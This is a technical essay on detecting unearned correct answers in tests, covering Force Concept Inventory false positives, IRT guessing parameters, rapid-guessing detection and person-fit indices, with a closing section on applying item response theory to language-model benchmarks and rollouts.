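In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), Yasuda, Mae and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,110 students starting introductory physics courses in Japan. The average score was 53%, the same as at Ohio State. They grouped the students by total score and calculated what fraction of each group got a question right but missed a sub-question.

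Wang and Bao give a formula for converting total scores into ability, and a score of 15 corresponds to θ = −0.12. At that ability, their fitted curves give the expected percentage of students who answered correctly by guessing. The table compares this percentage, under each of the two accounts of guessing described earlier, with the results from the sub-questions. All figures are percentages of all students who scored 15.

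| FCI question | Correct, fitted curve | Correct by guessing, if students work first | Correct by guessing, if students guess first | Correct but missed a sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| 6 | 87% | 4% | 23% | 57% |
| 7 | 75% | 8% | 24% | 62% |
| 16 | 68% | 16% | 34% | 55% |

On question 6, the usual working-first account predicts 4 spurious successes per 100 students, but the sub-questions showed 57. Even the guessing-first account predicts fewer than half as many as the sub-questions showed. The spurious share of correct answers must be at least the figure in the last column, because at most 100% of students can be right. If the Japanese students were right as often as the fitted curves predict, the spurious share was about 66% on question 6 and just over 80% on questions 7 and 16.

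So few average students get Question 5 right that most of their correct answers may well be lucky, even though the question looks much better in the table.

A student who understands the physics might slip on a sub-question and be wrongly counted as a false positive. If such students miss each sub-question 5% of the time, about 10% of them will miss at least one of two, which is far too few to explain false-positive rates above 50%. Yasuda and colleagues expect the larger error to be an undercount of false positives, because some students will also get the sub-questions right through bad reasoning.

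Whether a correct answer counts as a false positive depends on what the test is meant to measure. Yasuda and Taniguchi suspect that students who haven't studied circular motion get question 6 right from everyday experience. Someone who has seen objects fly off in a straight line has a decent reason to expect it again, even without knowing anything about forces. These answers count as false positives because the FCI is supposed to measure Newtonian understanding, but they wouldn't if the aim were only to find out whether students can predict the ball's path.

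For a student with 15 points, the four questions together contribute an average of 1.85 points of false positives, or 12% of the score. KAKEN, the Japanese database of publicly funded research, lists a similar figure of about 10% for mid-level students, based on 2,226 responses at 16 universities in Japan and the United States. The other 26 questions must also produce some false positives. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues extrapolated to those questions from question 5 and concluded that a student's true score can be less than half the raw score. A single question, especially a hard one, is limited evidence for such a large correction.

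### Asking students for their reasons

Yasuda and colleagues describe the 2010 interviews that led to the sub-questions. Sixteen students at three Japanese universities, all of whom had studied mechanics, took the test and then thought aloud as they explained each choice. About eight in ten of their correct answers to question 16 relied on misapplying the first law. This fits the estimate of just over 80% for students with average scores, though the interview figure comes from very few people.

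*A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) gives complete results for ten interviews on questions 21 to 24, which are about a rocket in space. The students gave 26 correct answers, and the researchers judged three of them to be false positives. One was close to a pure guess. The student couldn't imagine what outer space would be like and said, "Somehow, I just think this is the answer." The other two came from students who treated motion as a kind of force.

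In these interviews, c predicts the total number of false positives fairly well. With Wang and Bao's estimates and the working-first account, we would expect three or four of the 26 correct answers to be guesses. But c did not predict which questions would have the false positives. Question 23 has the lowest c of the four, at 5%, yet two of its seven correct answers were false positives. Question 22 has the highest, at 26%, but none of its five correct answers were false positives. With so few interviews, this mismatch could easily be chance.

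Interviews can also mislead, because a student may have had a good reason and explained it badly. The researcher has to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give. Hull and colleagues recognised that one of the students who mixed up motion and force might have meant something correct, but they refused to assume a meaning the student hadn't expressed and counted the answer as a false positive.

A two-tier test collects reasons from many more students. The first tier is an ordinary multiple-choice question, and in the second the student chooses the reason for their answer. A simple estimate of the spurious share is the fraction of correct answers that come with a wrong reason. If 70 of 100 students answer correctly and 18 of those 70 choose a wrong reason, the estimate is 18/70, or about 26%.

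But students can guess the reason too. If those without a valid reason pick blindly from four reasons, a quarter of them will pick the right one. The 18 are then three quarters of the spurious successes, so the true number is 24 and the spurious share is 34%. This correction assumes blind guessing, the same assumption that makes c hard to interpret, and students may also recognise a good reason they would never have thought of. Asking students to write out their reasons avoids both problems, but someone has to read what they write.

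### Why c is often not 1/k

The 30 values of c that Wang and Bao estimated for the FCI range from 2% to 34% and average 14.5%. Twenty-one are below 20%, the chance that a blind guess on an FCI question is correct.

The most likely reason for the low values is wrong options that attract weak students. Test designers often include such options on purpose, and Han's *Fixing c Parameter in 3PLM* lists adding them as one way to discourage guessing. If 60% of the weakest students hold a misconception that one of the options expresses, and the other 40% guess blindly among all five, the floor is 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, which is the estimate for question 5.

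Some researchers therefore doubt that c is at all useful for tests like the FCI. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) cites an analysis that plotted success on each question against total score and found very small guessing parameters, which suggests that the two-parameter model may be enough. But a guessing parameter near zero would not mean that correct answers rest on sound reasoning. On question 16, for example, a student who always chooses the wrong option before taking physics may always answer correctly afterwards through faulty reasoning.

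Partial knowledge raises the floor. If half of the weakest students can eliminate two of five options and the rest guess blindly, the floor is about 27%, compared with 20% if they all guess blindly.

The two effects can also cancel. If 40% of the weakest students fall for a misconception on a five-option question, and the other 60% rule out two options and guess among the remaining three, the floor is 0.6 × 1/3 = 20%. Then c equals 1/k although nobody guesses blindly, so finding c near 1/k is weak evidence that guesses are blind.

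A test without right answers can also have a floor above zero. de Ayala (2022) describes a true/false questionnaire on neuroticism, where people who aren't neurotic sometimes tick "true" for a neurotic behaviour because they are tired or not paying attention. The three-parameter model fits such data too, but the "guessing parameter" then measures carelessness.

### Answers too fast to be worked out

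The three-parameter model doesn't identify who guessed. In *Some Comments About Guessing*, Wright maintained that only a small proportion of people guess much. *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, which defends the one-parameter model, argues that in most cases there is no lucky guessing. If so, adding a guessing parameter penalises everyone, especially low scorers who knew the answer, because the model attributes part of their success to luck.

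Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes, which gives some independent evidence of guessing. A student who answers a long question in two seconds can't have read it. Researchers call this rapid guessing, and it is common on tests that have no consequences for the student.

An early statistical treatment came from Schnipke and Scrams in 1997. As *Testing the within state distribution in mixture models* describes it, they modelled response times as a mixture of two states, one of them rapid guessing. If π is the fraction of answers that are rapid guesses, and r(t) and s(t) describe how common a time t is among rapid guesses and worked answers, then

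probability that an answer at time t was a rapid guess = πr(t) / [πr(t) + (1 − π)s(t)]

Suppose 10% of answers to a question are rapid guesses, and a four-second response time is 20 times as common among rapid guesses as among worked answers. A four-second answer then has a 69% chance of being a rapid guess, so almost a third of answers given at that speed are worked.

Most researchers use a simpler cut-off. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* describes using a percentage of the average time for the question, such as 10%, 15% or 20%. If a question takes a minute on average, answers given in under 6, 9 or 12 seconds would count as rapid guesses. In 2005, Wise and Kong used cut-offs to measure students' motivation as the fraction of each student's answers that were slow enough to show real work.

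Accuracy can help check whether fast answers are blind guesses. On a four-option question, about 25% of blind guesses should be right, so 52 correct answers out of 200 fast ones would fit very well. If half of the 200 came from students who remembered the answer from seeing the question before, about 125 would be right.

This is a real test only if the researcher sets the cut-off without looking at accuracy. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes a popular method in which the researcher inspects both response times and accuracy, and places the cut-off so that accuracy is close to chance below it and clearly higher above it. Fast answers will then be near chance largely because the researcher chose the cut-off to make them so. For questions where guessing is unlikely to work, such as those with written answers, the researcher may set the chance level to zero.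 Rapid guesses then contribute almost nothing to the number of correct answers.

Response-time cut-offs for identifying rapid guesses misclassify a fair number of answers. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods with a separate measure of how quickly each person could make a simple choice. The methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of cases for Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% for others. Missed guesses outnumbered false alarms, so these methods undercount rapid guesses. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* reports that some errors are inevitable because the response times of engaged and disengaged answers overlap. It also reports that researchers don't agree on which method to use.

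### Taking rapid guesses out of the score

Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built response times into an item response model, which they call the effort-moderated model. For an answer slower than the cut-off, the probability of success follows the usual three-parameter curve. For a faster answer to a question with k options, it is simply

P = 1/k

This second formula does not include ability, so a rapid answer, right or wrong, does not affect the estimate of the student's ability. The formula for slower answers still has a guessing parameter, because a student can work on a question for a while and then guess.

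A student would get 90% right on a test of 50 four-option questions but gets bored and clicks through the last ten. On average, the student would get 36 of the first 40 questions right and 2.5 of the last ten, for a total of 38.5, or 77%. Under the ordinary three-parameter model, the boredom would lower the student's ability estimate. The effort-moderated model would estimate ability from only the first 40 answers. It also gives a direct estimate of how many correct answers came from rapid guesses, here 2.5 out of 38.5, or 6%.

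Wise and DeMars compared the two models on one real and one simulated data set that contained rapid guessing. The effort-moderated model fitted better and estimated the question parameters more accurately, and its ability estimates agreed better with other measures of proficiency. *Investigating the impact of noneffortful responses* reports that when 10% of the answers in a three-parameter analysis were given without effort, the analysis biased ability estimates by up to 0.15 standard deviations on average and misclassified up to 7% of students. The effort-moderated model reduced both the bias and the misclassification.

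These results also show that c can't be used to measure effort, because students can guess rapidly on questions they could easily have solved. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* notes that rapid guessing can't be observed directly and lists two other kinds of indirect evidence: students' own reports of effort and unusual response patterns, which person-fit indices are designed to detect.

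Response times would probably miss most of the false positives on the FCI. A student who infers from their constant speed that the car and truck exert equal forces may take as long to answer as one who uses Newton's third law. Fast answers mainly reveal blind guesses and perhaps some recall.

### Does a short trace mean a guess?

These studies of rapid guessing all concern human or simulated test takers, so none of them tested whether the length of a language model's trace is equivalent to response time.

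The length of a model's trace may not be a reliable sign of guessing. A student who answers in two seconds hasn't had time to read the question, but a model that writes a two-line trace has still processed all of it. The trace may be short because the question is easy, because the model recalls the answer, or because the model did some of the work without writing it down. Yu and colleagues studied a small model whose answers often hardly depended on its trace. A long trace can also end in a guess, as in the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found after confused reasoning.

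The accuracy check for rapid answers would be easy to adapt. A researcher could take multiple-choice questions, set a length cut-off in advance, and compare the accuracy of the shorter traces with 1/k. Accuracy near 1/k would suggest blind guessing. If it were much higher, the researcher would still have to find out whether the model had recalled the answers or worked them out with brief reasoning.

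## Person-fit indices: how they work and what they detect

A person-fit index measures how unusual a respondent's row in the response matrix is. It needs only right-or-wrong scores, so analysts can calculate it for a test that recorded no response times or reasons. *Person Fit Statistics* quotes a common statement of the aim, which is to find rows that are unlikely under a response model or unusual compared with other respondents' rows. Some indices need a fitted response model, while others need only the other respondents' answers.

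For example, a respondent with a known ability of 0 might answer five questions that follow the one-parameter (Rasch) model, with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The chances of a right answer are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%. Three possible patterns with three right answers are 11100, 11001 and 00111, where 1 is a right answer, 0 is a wrong one, and the easiest question comes first. The first pattern follows the expected order, with right answers on the three easiest questions. The second includes a surprising success on the hardest question, and the third reverses the expected order, with right answers only on the three hardest.

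### Comparing a respondent with the others

The simplest index counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of questions where the respondent missed the easier one and got the harder one right. A question is easier if more respondents got it right. If questions are ordered from easiest to hardest and 1 marks a right answer, the pattern 11100 has no errors. The pattern 11001 has two, because the respondent got question 5 right but missed questions 3 and 4. The pattern 00111 has six.

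The largest possible count depends on the total score. With S right answers out of n questions, it is S(n − S), here 3 × 2 = 6. *Package 'PerFit'* (Tendeiro, 2025), the manual for a free program that calculates these indices, therefore also includes a normed count, which is the count divided by this maximum. The three patterns have normed counts of 0, 0.33 and 1.

The normed index U3 also takes account of how far apart the questions are. Let π be the proportion of respondents who got a question right, and give the question a weight of ln(π/(1 − π)). If T is the sum of the weights of the questions that the respondent got right, then

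U3 = (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_min)

where T_max and T_min are the largest and smallest sums possible with the same number of right answers. If the proportions equal the five chances above, the weights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. For 11001, T is 1, T_max is 3 and T_min is −3, so U3 is 0.33. This matches the normed Guttman count because the weights are evenly spaced. If two questions were almost equally hard, missing the slightly easier one and getting the other right would still be a full Guttman error, but it would hardly change U3.

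H^T compares the respondent's pattern with everyone else's. It is the sum of the covariances between that pattern and each of the others, divided by the largest sum possible given everyone's total score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement about which questions are hard, and 0 means no agreement on average. In the earlier matrix of four models, Model D got only questions 1 and 5 right. Its covariance is 0 with A, −0.12 with B and −0.04 with C, and the largest possible sum is 0.24, so its H^T is −0.67.

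Model B's pattern in that matrix, 11110, looks perfectly orderly, but its H^T is 0 because its agreement with C cancels its disagreement with D. Linacre (2012) discusses a cut-off of 0.22 in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* but thinks each data set may need its own simulation to set one. At 0.22, B would look aberrant only because D is in the comparison group. Four respondents are too few for H^T, but a larger group with many unusual members could have the same problem.

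### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit start from the squared residual of each answer. With X = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P the model's probability of a right answer,

z² = (X − P)² / [P(1 − P)]

The squared residual simplifies to (1 − P)/P for a right answer and P/(1 − P) for a wrong one. For a right answer on question 5, where P is 12%, it is 7.4.

Outfit is the plain average of z² over the questions, so one very surprising answer can dominate it. Infit is Σ(X − P)² / ΣP(1 − P), which gives more weight to questions close to the respondent's own level. Both should be around 1 if the model holds. Winsteps' *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics* lists values for some typical patterns on 16 questions, again with the easiest first:

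| Pattern | Diagnosis | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 0110110100 000 | As the model predicts | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 111 1111100000 000 | Too orderly | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 111 1111000000 001 | Lucky guess | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 011 1111110000 000 | Careless slip | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 111 1000011110 000 | Special knowledge | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The lucky guess and the careless slip get identical values because the two patterns are mirror images, and the indices measure how surprising the answers are in either direction. An analyst has to look at the row to see whether the respondent gained or lost a mark.

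The special-knowledge pattern matters more for spurious successes. This respondent missed four questions of medium difficulty and got four harder ones right, yet both indices are close to 1. Someone who had memorised the answers to the four harder questions would produce the same row, and neither index would give much reason for suspicion.

Even a clear misfit can have many causes. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* credits Wright with a 1977 list that includes guessing, cheating, sleeping, fumbling, plodding and cultural bias. *Person Fit Statistics* adds that response patterns can be too predictable, for instance when a scorer marks as wrong all the questions a respondent never reached.

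### The standardised log-likelihood, lz

The index lz is one of the most popular. It starts from the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

A low value means an improbable pattern, but how low is normal depends on the questions and on the respondent's ability. So lz subtracts the mean of l under the model and divides by its standard deviation:

E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

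Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P/(1 − P))]²

lz = [l − E(l)] / √Var(l)

For the five questions, E(l) is −2.588 and Var(l) is 1.233, which gives a standard deviation of 1.110. The pattern 11100 has l = −1.574, so its lz is (−1.574 + 2.588)/1.110, or +0.91. For 11001, l is −3.574 and lz is −0.89. Analysts commonly flag a respondent when lz is below −1.645, the 5th percentile of a standard normal distribution.

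| Pattern | Probability | Normed Guttman errors and U3 | Outfit | Infit | lz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 20.7% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.91 |
| 11001 | 2.8% | 0.33 | 1.85 | 1.39 | −0.89 |
| 00111 | 0.05% | 1 | 4.24 | 3.36 | −4.49 |

The respondent with 11001 had only a 12% chance of getting the hardest question right and did so, but lz is far from the cut-off because it depends on all five answers and the other four are ordinary. A clear flag requires a pattern like 00111, where the respondent misses both easy questions and gets both hard ones right.

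A single unexpected answer affects lz even less on a longer test. Moving one right answer from question 3 to question 5 lowers lz by 1.8 here, but the same change would lower it by less than 0.6 on a test of 50 questions with ten at each difficulty.

Some unearned correct answers even raise lz. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds ln(P/(1 − P)) to l, and this term is negative only if P is below one half. If a respondent had a 60% chance of answering a question properly but reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the response pattern looks more normal than if the bad reasoning had produced a wrong answer.

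### One answer at a time

The squared residual can also be used on its own to test a single answer. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* compares it with cut-offs of 1.64, 2.71 and 3.84, which correspond to significance levels of 20%, 10% and 5% if the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution. The correct answer to question 5 has a squared residual of 7.4, which exceeds all three cut-offs, although lz for the whole pattern 11001 was unremarkable.

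The chi-squared approximation is poor for a single yes-or-no answer, though. A right answer exceeds 3.84 whenever P is below 21%, so under the model our respondent would exceed it on question 5 in 12% of attempts. A wrong answer on question 1 is equally unlikely and would also be flagged. About 22% of respondents with ability 0 would have at least one flagged answer on this five-question test, even if they all followed the model.

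A flagged right answer isn't necessarily a lucky guess, either. If respondents work first and guess when stuck, and one guess in five succeeds, about 60% of right answers to question 5 from people with ability 0 would be guesses and 40% would be earned. Question 5 would account for only 35% of all the lucky guesses on the test. Most of the others would fall on questions 3 and 4, where the value for a right answer doesn't exceed the 3.84 cutoff.

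The person response function judges a respondent's answers in groups, a compromise between judging each answer alone and judging them all together. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001), in *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research*, sort the questions by difficulty into groups, for example eight groups of ten, and calculate the fraction of each group that a respondent got right. The fractions should never rise as the questions get harder, and a statistical test checks whether any rise is too large to be chance. This shows at which difficulty levels the unexpected answers occur. Too few correct answers on easy questions suggest carelessness, and too many on hard ones suggest guessing.

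The test is cautious by design, and it assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, which the two- and three-parameter models don't guarantee because their curves can cross. It also seems badly suited to detecting blind guessing, because it looks for a rise in the success rate, and the rate for a respondent who guesses on all the hard questions will level off at about 1/k.

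### A guessing parameter makes luck unsurprising

The numbers so far come from a model in which a right answer is nearly impossible when a question is far too hard. Adding a guessing parameter of c = 0.2 to the five questions raises the chance of a right answer on question 5 from 12% to 30%. The squared residual for a right answer to that question drops from 7.4 to 2.4, below the 5% cut-off, and lz for the response pattern 11001 rises from −0.89 to −0.23.

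The guessing parameter c limits how surprising a right answer can be. Since P can't fall below c, the squared residual of a right answer can't exceed (1 − c)/c. On a four-option question with c = 0.25, that limit is 3, so no right answer can exceed the 3.84 cutoff, however weak the respondent.

The squared residual of a wrong answer has no such ceiling. With c = 0.2, a slip on question 1 has a squared residual of 9.5, up from 7.4, so it no longer matches that of the lucky guess. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) give the same explanation in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*: under the three-parameter model anyone may guess right, while the chance of success on an easy question can get arbitrarily close to 1. An index built on that model will tend to detect careless respondents more easily than lucky ones.

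If the response model includes the guessing parameter c, lucky successes count as normal, and person-fit indices will mostly detect something else. If the model leaves c out, lucky successes can show up as misfit, but so can copying, unusual schooling, or a response model that is wrong for everyone.

Rasch advocates choose to leave c out. *Guessing* argues that counting lucky guesses as signs of ability causes confusion, and that analysts should detect and manage them through misfit. In *Some Comments About Guessing*, Wright even defines a lucky guess as an improbable right answer. But that definition leaves out most of the guesses in our example. A right guess on question 3 can be just as lucky as one on question 5, but its squared residual is only 1.

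### Estimating ability from the same answers

In the example we knew the respondent's ability, but analysts normally have to estimate it from the same answers they are checking. The estimate is the ability that makes those answers most probable, so lz understates how unusual they are. The spread of lz across normal respondents is then too small, and a cut-off of −1.645 flags fewer than 5% of them.

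Snijders published a correction for long tests in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it again by a shorter route. The numerator of lz is a weighted sum of the differences between answers and expectations:

W = Σ (X − P)w, with w = ln(P/(1 − P))

An error in the estimated ability changes every P, and so changes W by about that error times ΣP′w, where P′ is the slope of each question's curve. But on a long test, the error in the ability estimate is itself approximately a weighted sum of the same differences X − P. Substituting one sum into the other and working out the variance gives

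corrected variance = Σ w²P(1 − P) − Var(θ̂)(ΣP′w)²

where θ̂ is the estimated ability. The first term is the ordinary variance in lz. The second can't be negative, which explains why simulations always found that estimating ability reduced the spread. The first published version of the derivation contained an error, and Sinharay posted a corrected one in October 2026.

The size of the correction depends on the respondent's ability. On a long test with equal numbers of questions at our five difficulties, the second term is zero at ability 0, because the easy and hard questions balance. At ability 2, it removes 47% of the variance, so an uncorrected lz of −1.20 is as unusual as −1.645 should be. An analyst who skips the correction will miss many odd patterns among the strongest respondents.

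Sinharay also found that textbooks and software had copied an unnecessary adjustment to the mean from Snijders's paper. In simulations of a 12-question test with one common ability estimate, the index flagged 1.6% of normal respondents at the 1% level with the adjustment and 1.2% without it. On 72 questions, the figures were 1.3% and 1.1%.

Short tests distort lz in the opposite direction. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) shows that with few questions the distribution of lz has a long tail of low values, so a cut-off taken from the normal distribution flags too many people. In our five-question example, with ability known, 11% of normal respondents fall below −1.645. When the test is short and ability is also estimated, the two errors act in opposite directions, so strict cut-offs tend to flag too many normal respondents and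 loose ones too few.

Snijders's correction assumes that the respondent is answering normally, so it can't correct for unearned successes that inflate the ability estimate. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a respondent with ability −1 whose extra right answers move the estimate to about 0. At that estimate, the same successes look much less surprising. In the extreme case, a respondent who gets every answer right has an orderly response pattern regardless of the reasoning behind the answers. Tendeiro's program returns no value for such respondents on several of its indices.

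### How many unearned successes do the indices catch?

Karabatsos ran the best-known comparison in 2003, testing 36 indices on simulated data. Tendeiro lists this study among several in which H^T did relatively well. *Adjusted Rasch Person Fit Statistics* found that H^T clearly outperformed four indices based on the Rasch model when tests had 20 or 30 questions, but found no such advantage when they had 10.

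Armstrong and colleagues measured how often lz detects correct answers that a respondent didn't earn. They simulated a test of 121 questions and marked 18 randomly chosen answers right for each respondent. Some of those answers were already right, so fewer than 18 changed. The table gives the percentage of these respondents that lz flagged when ability had to be estimated.

| True ability | Wrong answers turned right, at c ≈ 0.2 | Flagged, c ≈ 0.1 | Flagged, c ≈ 0.2 | Flagged, c ≈ 0.25 |
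|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 13.2 | 99% | 88% | 75% |
| −1 | 9.9 | 83% | 56% | 41% |
| 0 | 7.3 | 48% | 28% | 20% |

Detection is excellent for very weak respondents but poor for average ones, and it gets worse as c rises. These conditions are favourable, since few real tests have 121 questions with difficulties spread evenly over the whole range of ability.

On easy tests, lz can flag respondents with unearned successes less often than normal respondents. When all the difficulties were between −2.7 and −1 and ability was known to be −1, lz flagged 4.9% of normal respondents but only 0.07% of those who had 36 questions marked right for them. Most of the unearned successes were on questions that the respondents had a better than even chance of answering correctly anyway, so these successes made the response patterns look more regular.

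*An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* used a 40-question test, which is a more realistic length. For average respondents under the three-parameter model, lz detected 30.5% of those who had been given the answers to the four hardest questions. When the four questions were chosen at random from the harder half of the test, it detected 8.4%, barely more than the 5% it should flag when nothing is wrong.

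The procedure named in the title is meant to correct the ability estimate by removing answers with large squared residuals and estimating ability again from the rest. It repeats this until the set of removed answers stops changing, then calculates lz over all the questions. With the loosest residual cut-off, 1.64, the detection rate rose to 91.4% for the hardest four questions and 47.3% for the random four. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% when the question parameters were known. When they were estimated too, the procedure flagged up to 6.6% of respondents in data with no aberrant answers.

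The same simulations also had respondents guess at random on some of the harder questions, with a 20% chance of success. Detection was highest for the most able respondents, at 34.7% with ordinary lz when they guessed on a tenth of the test. But these respondents lost marks by guessing on questions they could have solved. Detection was lowest for the weakest respondents, because their average chance of a right answer under the model was already 20.3%, and replacing it with a 20% guess changed almost nothing that a person-fit index could detect.

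### When the response model is wrong

An ordinary respondent can appear to misfit if the model is wrong. Suppose blind guesses succeed a quarter of the time, but the analyst fits a Rasch model, which doesn't account for guessing. For a respondent with ability −2 on a question of difficulty 1, the model predicts a 5% chance of a correct answer, while the real chance is 29%. Each correct answer from such a respondent produces a squared standardized residual of about 20.

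In practice, the fitted difficulties would shift to absorb some of this, making the effect harder to predict. Hong, Monroe and Falk (2020), in *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, simulated data from one response model and analysed them with another. They found that false-alarm rates at particular ability levels could be much too high even when the overall rate was fairly accurate, and that respondents with extreme abilities were the most likely to be affected.

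An index can have the intended overall false-positive rate and still flag weak respondents far too often. If it wrongly flags 20% of the weakest tenth of respondents and 3.3% of everyone else, the overall rate is 5%, as intended. An analyst who checked only that rate would miss the problem and might conclude that weak respondents guess a great deal.

### Why a flag rate is not a spurious share

The proportion of respondents an index flags depends largely on the cut-off. It also can't be read as the spurious share, which is a proportion of right answers, not of respondents. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* reports that on a real 26-question intelligence test with 1,000 test takers, ordinary lz flagged 5.5% at the 5% level, about what we would expect if nobody had answered oddly. At the 1% level it flagged 2%, so a few people may have answered oddly.

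Normal respondents also have spurious successes. In the simulated test of 121 questions, respondents with ability 0 and no altered answers got about 73 right. If they worked on each question first and guessed only when stuck, about 12 of those 73 correct answers were lucky guesses, a spurious share of 17%. Armstrong and colleagues found that lz flagged 3.7% of these respondents when it was calculated from estimated ability. All of these flags were false alarms because the model already included guessing.

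An analyst who knew the detection and false-alarm rates could at least estimate how many respondents were aberrant:

aberrant fraction = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In one simulation in the purification study, 150 of the 1,000 respondents were aberrant, divided equally among three kinds of behaviour. Ordinary lz detected 32.8% of them and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the others. It therefore flagged about 83 respondents, 34 of them wrongly. Applying the formula to this 8.3% flag rate gives the true rate of 15%.

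Nobody knows the detection rate in real data. With the same flag rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate is 13% of respondents if the detection rate is 30.5%, as for the four hardest questions, and 97% if it is 8.4%, as for the four random ones. Neither figure measures how many of those respondents' right answers were unearned.

The Force Concept Inventory shows that the indices can completely miss spurious successes. More than half of average students got question 6 right without understanding the physics, yet a right answer from such a student has a squared residual of only 0.15. The curve was fitted to data that included these students, so the model gives a right answer a high probability whether or not the student understood the physics.

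## Treating language models and rollouts as test takers

Researchers who apply item response theory to AI usually give many models the same benchmark and treat each model as a test taker. Someone with only one model could instead run it many times and treat each rollout as a test taker. A third option is to judge each rollout on several criteria, with the rollout as the test taker and the criteria as the questions. The guessing parameter c and person fit mean something different in each case.

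| Rows | Columns | What c would be | What an unusual row would be | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Questions | Success rate of models far too weak for the question | A model that succeeds and fails on unexpected questions | A benchmark, or one question across many models |
| Rollouts of one model | Questions | Impossible to estimate, since every row has the same ability | Chance, unless one rollout covers the whole test | One question, but only its success rate |
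| Rollouts on one question | Criteria, such as steps | Chance that a very poor rollout meets the criterion anyway | A rollout that meets hard criteria and misses easy ones | A single trace |

Only the last layout says anything about a single trace, and it requires someone to read the traces first.

### Do models need a guessing parameter?

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Adding a guessing parameter never improved BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. But most of the benchmarks scored whether the language models refused harmful requests, and the models wrote free-form replies. They had no list of options to guess from, so the result is only weak evidence about multiple-choice exams.

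Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. Adding the guessing parameter c lowered the average misfit per answer (the negative log-likelihood) from 0.127 to 0.124 on MMLU and left it at 0.389 on the maths problems. This difference makes sense, because a model can guess among four options but hardly among all numbers. But the gain on MMLU is tiny, and an extra parameter nearly always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it.

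The estimates of c were fairly repeatable within one language. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves of 51 and fitted the maths problems separately in each half, the two rankings of the questions by c correlated at 0.71 on average. This is a little odd, since c should be close to zero for every question that asks for a number. The prior could produce this agreement even if c doesn't measure guessing. On an easy question, hardly any models are weak enough to provide evidence about c, so the estimate stays near its starting value in both halves.

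The rankings of questions by c correlated at only about 0.35 between languages on both benchmarks. The correlations were higher for difficulty, at 0.47 on the maths problems and 0.51 on MMLU, and much lower for discrimination, at about 0.10. So the value of c for the English version of a question poorly predicts the value for the German version, even though a translated multiple-choice question keeps its options. Dhar and colleagues did not test whether c changed for individual questions, because that would have taken far more models than they had.

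Weak models can also do much worse than chance. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 medical exam questions and grouped the questions by fitted difficulty. One small Mistral model got 73.1% of the easiest group right but only 2.6% of the hardest. Blind guessing would average 10% even with ten options per question. The low score is partly circular, because questions are placed in the hardest group when models miss them. But it also fits the pattern on human tests, where tempting wrong options lower the floor below 1/k.

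### Why rerunning one model doesn't reveal the floor

A success rate alone is compatible with any spurious share, as the earlier table for an accuracy of 70% showed. Knowing the floor, which is the height of the curve at very low ability, would narrow the range. But all the rollouts come from a model with the same ability, so they show the height of the curve only at that ability.

Adding questions doesn't help either, because each one adds its own difficulty, slope and floor parameters. For one model, ten questions give ten success rates but have 30 parameters. If ten models of different ability attempt the same ten questions, their 100 success rates can be used to estimate the 30 question parameters and ten abilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) likewise notes that querying a fixed model repeatedly may reduce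 the noise in its answers but doesn't add independent respondents to the sample.

Person-fit indices also fail in this layout. A researcher normally samples the rollouts on each question separately, so the seventh attempt at question 1 has nothing to do with the seventh attempt at question 2. Shuffling the attempts within each column would produce different rows but equally good data, so a very low lz for row 7 is an accident of how the attempts were numbered.

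Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, tried something similar to having a model play weaker test takers. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, 1,300 personas that matched the Korean adult population in age, education, region and sex, and asked each persona to rate its own skills with computers and mobile devices. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% of real respondents gave themselves the lowest rating on every computer question, but none of the personas did.

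These were self-ratings, so they don't prove that a model can't imitate a weak maths student. But the missing respondents were the least skilled, and estimates of the guessing parameter c depend on that group. Changing the instructions, the order of the rating categories and the information about each persona didn't fill this gap. A smaller model or an earlier training checkpoint would be a more convincing source of low-ability answers, though it might also guess differently.

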